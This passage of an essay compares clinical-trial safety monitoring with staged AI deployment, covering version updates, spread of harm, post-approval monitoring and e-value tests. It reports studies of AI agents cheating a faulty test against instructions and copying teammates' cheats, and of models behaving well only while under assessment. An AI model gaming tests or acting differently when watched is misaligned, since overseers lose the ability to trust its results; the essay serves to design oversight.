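A trial's protocol fixes the drug and the dose. When the aducanumab investigators raised the dose midway, the early patients' results became a poor guide to the later ones. AI developers change their products more often. The log of measured models in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gained five successive models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and April 2026.

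A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the best model at the end of a seven-month hold has a horizon nearly four times as long as that of the best model at the start. The pace is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend shows how quickly a safety record can come to describe an obsolete product, but because the tasks are mostly software tasks, it doesn't show whether newer models are safer.

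Whether members' months on an old version still count after an update depends on what causes the harm. If members gradually stop consulting a pharmacist, the habit carries over to the next version, so their months on both versions count. If the harm comes from one version's mistakes, the count starts again with each new version. Suppose the developer replaces its model every four months and a mistake takes six months to put someone in hospital. The extra visits would begin while members were using the next version, and the insurer might blame the wrong one. The insurer therefore needs a record of which version each member used and when.

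Analysts can also use the old version's record to help judge the new one. Suppose version 1 had 160 events in the first cohort and 160 in the comparison group over four months. In its first month, version 2 has 60 events in the first cohort and 40 in the comparison group. The log hazard ratios are 0 for version 1 and 0.41 for version 2, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.20. The analyst averages the two results, weighting version 2's by 1/0.20² and version 1's by 1/(0.11² + σ²), where σ is the typical difference in log hazard ratio between successive versions.

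| Typical difference between versions | Estimated HR for version 2 | Probability that version 2 raises the hazard by more than a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None (σ = 0) | 1.10 | 9% |
| About 20% (σ = 0.2) | 1.25 | 51% |
| About 50% (σ = 0.4) | 1.39 | 71% |
| Version 1 ignored | 1.50 | 81% |

If the insurer withdraws a version when this probability exceeds 50%, the choice of σ determines whether it withdraws the version. With a long series of versions, the insurer could estimate how much they usually differ, but two are too few.

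The table also covers only harm that starts immediately. After one month, any reassurance about late harm comes entirely from version 1. If the developer keeps the old model running, the insurer can leave a random group of members on version 1 after the upgrade. This allows a direct comparison between the versions and gives version 1's late effects time to appear.

### One person's exposure doesn't affect another

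Treating one patient usually has no effect on other patients, although vaccines can protect people who haven't had them. An AI system's effects can spread more widely, because users pass on what it tells them and AI agents that work in teams read one another's output.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how bad behaviour spreads between agents. The study covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code to fool it, and the instructions forbade this. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

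Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison isn't randomised, so the experiments that changed only the shared record are better evidence of cause. The effect also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

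On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Much of that delay is the time the behaviour takes to spread from one agent to another, but an analyst who saw only the totals might conclude that the harm itself is delayed. This kind of delay depends on how many others are exposed, and a small first cohort may never show it. If the insurer's 20,000 users are scattered among 300,000 members, a member with six close contacts in the plan has on average 0.4 who use the assistant, compared with all six after a full rollout.

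The usual repair is to randomise whole groups, such as all the members at one employer, so that most of a person's contacts are in the same condition. The cost is precision, because groups differ for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If λ is the expected number of events per group each month and k is the typical proportional difference between the groups' underlying rates, the variance of the cohort's count is multiplied by

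1 + λk²

With a k of 30% and the 40 events a month expected in the insurer's first cohort, the results are:

| How the 20,000 users are grouped | Expected events per group | Variance compared with independent members |
|---|---|---|
| 20 employers of 1,000 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 4 towns of 5,000 | 10 | 1.9 times |
| 1 region of 20,000 | 40 | 4.6 times |

With four towns, the insurer's false alarm and miss rates would be close to those given earlier for a doubled variance, about 1.5% and 5% a month. Comparing each town with its own record from before the rollout would remove lasting differences between towns and recover some precision. A single region would still be a poor choice, because the insurer couldn't separate the assistant's effect from anything else that happened there in the same month.

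Randomising groups instead of individual agents can greatly reduce statistical power. In Vaid's experiment, cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in tightly clustered ones. But each layout applied to a whole network, and there were only 12 networks, so the experiment had little power to tell whether the layout mattered, despite its roughly 3,000 agents. Randomising groups also does not remove influence between groups, and agents that read the same public code have no clear boundary between them.

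### Early users resemble later ones

The insurer drew its first cohort at random, but AI developers usually start with volunteers or selected partners. Suppose the assistant harms only members who take many medicines, doubling their emergency visits from 6 to 12 per 1,000 a month, while everyone else stays at 1. If a fifth of all members take many medicines, a full rollout raises the average from 2 to 3.2, a hazard ratio of 1.6. If only 5% of volunteers take many medicines, their average rises from 1.25 to 1.55, a ratio of 1.24. A cohort of 20,000 volunteers would then have about 31 emergency visits a month instead of 25, an increase that chance alone could easily produce.

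Reweighting the volunteers to match the full membership corrects this if the insurer knows which characteristics matter and has enough volunteers with each of them, but it can't represent people who weren't in the cohort. Unlike a patient in a trial, someone who wants to misuse a system may study the monitoring plan in order to defeat it. They may need months to find a weakness, and will then change methods when the developer blocks the first one.

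An AI system may also behave differently once testing ends. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who leaves a system alone until it has passed its safety assessment and interferes afterwards. During the assessment, its behaviour is identical to that of a safe system, so no statistical test can tell them apart. The expected number of extra harmful events is then at least

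(tasks after approval) × (rise in the event rate) × (chance that a safe system passes)

If a system has a 95% chance of passing and its event rate then rises from 1% to 5% over 1,000 unmonitored tasks, the expected number of extra events is 38. A stricter test reduces this number only if it also fails more safe systems. The argument also applies without an outside attacker, to a model that behaves well only while it is being assessed, if its behaviour during the assessment is indistinguishable from a safe model's. In one of Singh's experiments, a language model with only unreliable clues about its situation estimated the probability that the assessment was over at 7% on average during the assessment and 74% afterwards.

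The fix is to keep monitoring after approval, with the power to shut the system down. Singh tested this in 48 matched pairs of simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, against an attacker who knew the monitoring rule and could see the monitor's current reading. Violations fell from 12.0 to 3.8 per deployment, and the monitor raised no alarm in 48 deployments without interference. But it shut down 45 of the 48 attacked deployments, and the average number of tasks completed fell from 24 to 12.2. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.2 tasks would have produced about six violations, so roughly three quarters of the improvement came from running fewer tasks.

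These violations were visible as soon as a task ended. If each had become visible ten tasks later, the attacker could have caused up to about five more violations before the alarm.

### Medical AI that changes its own results

Researchers have studied monitoring after release most closely for medical software that predicts a diagnosis or a risk. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper proposes testing first whether the patients have changed, for instance in age or illness, and then whether the predictions have become less accurate.

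Testing for a change in patients can start immediately because it needs only the software's input data. Testing accuracy requires the true outcomes, which Dolin and colleagues describe as often late, costly or missing. As with a surrogate endpoint, the early test helps only if a change in patients predicts a change in outcomes. Dolin and colleagues leave out language models because they consider monitoring unsolved even for simpler predictive software.

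Monitoring is also difficult when doctors act on a prediction. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of software that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return without a follow-up appointment, and an appointment prevents half of those returns. If doctors arrange appointments for a quarter of the flagged patients, 35 return. If they come to trust the software and arrange appointments for three quarters, 25 return. The software appears to have become less accurate, although it hasn't changed and more patients are benefiting from it.

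Hospitals can correct for this by randomly assigning some patients to follow-up, or by adjusting for each patient's chance of receiving it. Randomising gives cleaner data but withholds appointments from some patients who might need them. Feng and colleagues list other biases that resemble those in an AI rollout, such as doctors using the software only for difficult cases or in settings it wasn't designed for. One advantage of their approach over a trial's rule is that it allows the software to change. The monitor checks whether the version in use meets a fixed standard, so an upgrade doesn't invalidate the monitoring, although the new version has no long-term record.

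### Events are common enough to count

Having many users helps AI developers measure harms that are uncommon but recurrent, but detecting small differences still takes a lot of data. In one of Singh's simulated robot tasks, unwanted events occurred 45% of the time. Ruling out a rise of one percentage point would take about 23,000 trials at the chosen error rates, and the assessment had 40. Ruling out a rise half that size would take roughly four times as many trials.

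A catastrophe that might happen once is harder to handle, because the rule would have to stop deployment before the first event. Suppose a dangerous system would cause a catastrophe with a constant hazard of 1% a month, and a safe one never would. Three analysts disagree about how likely the system is to be dangerous. The table shows how much a record without a catastrophe changes each analyst's estimate.

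| Probability that the system is dangerous, at the start | After 1 year without a catastrophe | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.55% |
| 0.1% | 0.089% | 0.055% |

The highest and lowest estimates start a hundredfold apart and remain about that far apart after five years. If all three analysts would accept a 2% risk, the first refuses to expand throughout the five years, while the other two always agree to expand. The zero-event bound has the same weakness, because a year without events can rule out a frequent catastrophe but not a rare one.

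Developers can count near misses instead. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks, and each of two safeguards fails to stop it once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 10 million tasks. But if the second safeguard fails half the time when the first has failed, perhaps because both rely on similar models, one gets through every 200,000 tasks, or 50 times as often. The developer can quickly measure the attempts and the first safeguard's failures. Joint failures are rare, so the developer has to assume their rate or estimate it by deliberately attacking the safeguards.

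So for the worst outcomes, the Bayesian calculation mainly makes the disagreement explicit, which has some value because people can then argue about the 10% and the 0.1% directly. A company would be misleading people if it presented the result as something it had learned from a safe year.

### Stopping ends the exposure

When a trial stops, doctors can stop prescribing the drug, although the rofecoxib follow-up was compatible with a risk that lasted for a year afterwards. A company can also switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy can keep running it.

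Suppose 200,000 people use the insurer's assistant and it doubles their hazard while they use it, causing 400 extra visits a month. If the insurer needs one month to detect the harm and another to withdraw the assistant, the total is 800 extra visits. If people instead have their own copies and their use halves each year, the total eventually reaches about 6,900.

The first cohort's head start protects later users from such a harm only if the insurer can withdraw the assistant in time. With published weights, the withdrawal time (w) has no limit, so no head start is long enough. The developer has to keep the model on its own computers until any harm would have been detected. For a harm that appears after six months and takes another month to detect, that means waiting seven months. Rival models would improve a great deal in that time, so the developer has a strong competitive reason not to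 wait.

Some harm can also remain after a hosted model is switched off. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. Replacing the agents removed most of the effect, so a plan for withdrawing agents should cover their memories and shared files as well as the model.

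People can't be reset this way. If the endoscopists' unaided skills did decline, turning off the AI would leave their patients worse off than before it was introduced, until the doctors regained those skills. The insurer's w would then have to include that recovery time.

### Someone independent decides

Unlike a trial's monitoring committee, an AI developer usually has a financial interest in the decision, because it earns the revenue from expanding. It also holds the data and chooses the threshold. In the insurer's example, holding for two months was worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeded 3.3%. If the company bears only a quarter of the cost of the harm, its own threshold is four times as high, or 13%. At the 7.1% probability in that example, it would expand without any dishonesty, even though members as a whole would be better off if it waited.

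Outside evaluators are the nearest equivalent to a committee, but they work under different terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material.

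Trial committees also keep interim results confidential, so secrecy alone isn't the problem. But a committee knows in advance which results should lead it to recommend stopping, and regulators can later examine the full data. METR reports that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. This doesn't disqualify an evaluator, since trial sponsors also pay committee members. However, an evaluator that needs a company's cooperation for its next assessment has less freedom than a committee appointed for a whole trial.

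A developer could close much of this gap by giving an outside group the complete event counts, a written rule, and permission to announce when a boundary has been crossed. Making the developer follow the rule would still require a contract or a law.

### Tests that stay valid at any look

Outsiders may also distrust the developer's prior. Instead of a Bayesian rule, they could ask for a test whose false-alarm rate stays below a set limit no matter how often anyone checks the data or why they stop. Statisticians build such tests from e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

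Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the insurer's assistant has no effect. Under that hypothesis, with two equal groups, the next event is equally likely to fall in either. A bettor who suspects a doubled hazard expects two thirds of the events in the first cohort, so each event there multiplies the money by 4/3 and each event in the comparison group multiplies it by 2/3. If the assistant has no effect, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair.

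The alarm sounds when the bettor's money reaches $20. If the bettor had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 when the assistant is harmless, always quitting at that point would leave the bettor with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter how many times the data are checked. The bettor's money equals the likelihood ratio from the insurer's earlier comparison of the two groups. With 66 events against 40, it is about $16, too little to trigger the alarm.

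*The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) applies this to survival data by adjusting the odds at each event for the number of people still under observation in each group. The bettor can use a prior to choose the bets. A bad prior makes the test slow to detect a real effect, but the limit on false alarms still holds. Uber's sequential test and Singh's monitor use the same principle. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that some standard tools for adaptive clinical trials are formally equivalent to tests of this kind.

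The flexibility can reduce statistical power. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a trial with 20 equally spaced looks and a 2.5% limit on false positives. Conventional boundaries had 86.1% power, an e-value test had 72.3%, and a Bayesian rule had 68.8%. To meet the limit, they had to raise the Bayesian rule's threshold from a posterior probability of 97.5% to about 99.8%, because at 97.5% its false-positive rate was about 13.5%. Conventional boundaries are therefore usually the better choice for a trial with a fixed schedule. The e-value test had more power than conventional boundaries under continuous monitoring, which is possible for AI systems because they can record events continuously.

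These tests also suit auditors who choose each test case after seeing the last result. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor bet that a system performs below a required standard on some type of case. If the standard is 90% correct and the auditor suspects 60%, each failure multiplies the auditor's money by 4 and each success multiplies it by 2/3. Three failures in the first four cases turn $1 into about $43, enough to raise an alarm. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with only 20 cases. But a pass shows only that this auditor's search didn't find a weakness, unless the search is good enough to find any weakness eventually.

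Evidence from successive versions of a model can be combined too. Ter Schure and colleagues multiply e-values from separate trials that test the same hypothesis. Here, that hypothesis would be that no version is harmful. Multiplying can let a few safe versions hide a dangerous one. If separate $1 bets on four versions end with $0.30 for each of three and $100 for the fourth, the product is only $2.70. Averaging the four results gives about $25, which raises the alarm.

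None of this solves the problem of delay. Suppose the assistant doubles the hazard only after three months. Until then, each group has 40 events a month, and someone who bets on a doubled hazard from the start loses almost all of their stake. The table shows how long the alarm takes to go off after the harm begins, if the counts match their expected values.

| When the bets start | Money after three clean months | Further time until the alarm |
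|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Less than $0.000001 | 2.5 months |
| Month 4, when the harm begins | $1 | 0.4 months |
| One twelfth of the money in each of months 1 to 12 | $0.75 | 0.8 months |

Spreading the money over possible starting dates avoids most of the loss even when the delay is unknown. But the division is in effect a prior on the delay, and if a harm began after month 12, all the money would already be committed to earlier dates. No way of betting can produce evidence of the harm in the first three months. The guarantee also limits only false alarms, and missing the harm is the greater danger when it appears late.

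A late benefit causes the opposite problem. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest stopping for futility when an interval for the effect, valid at every look, lies entirely below the smallest worthwhile benefit. With enough early data, the interval will narrow around zero before a slow treatment has begun to work. The rule will then stop an effective treatment, even though the interval is correct about the effect so far.
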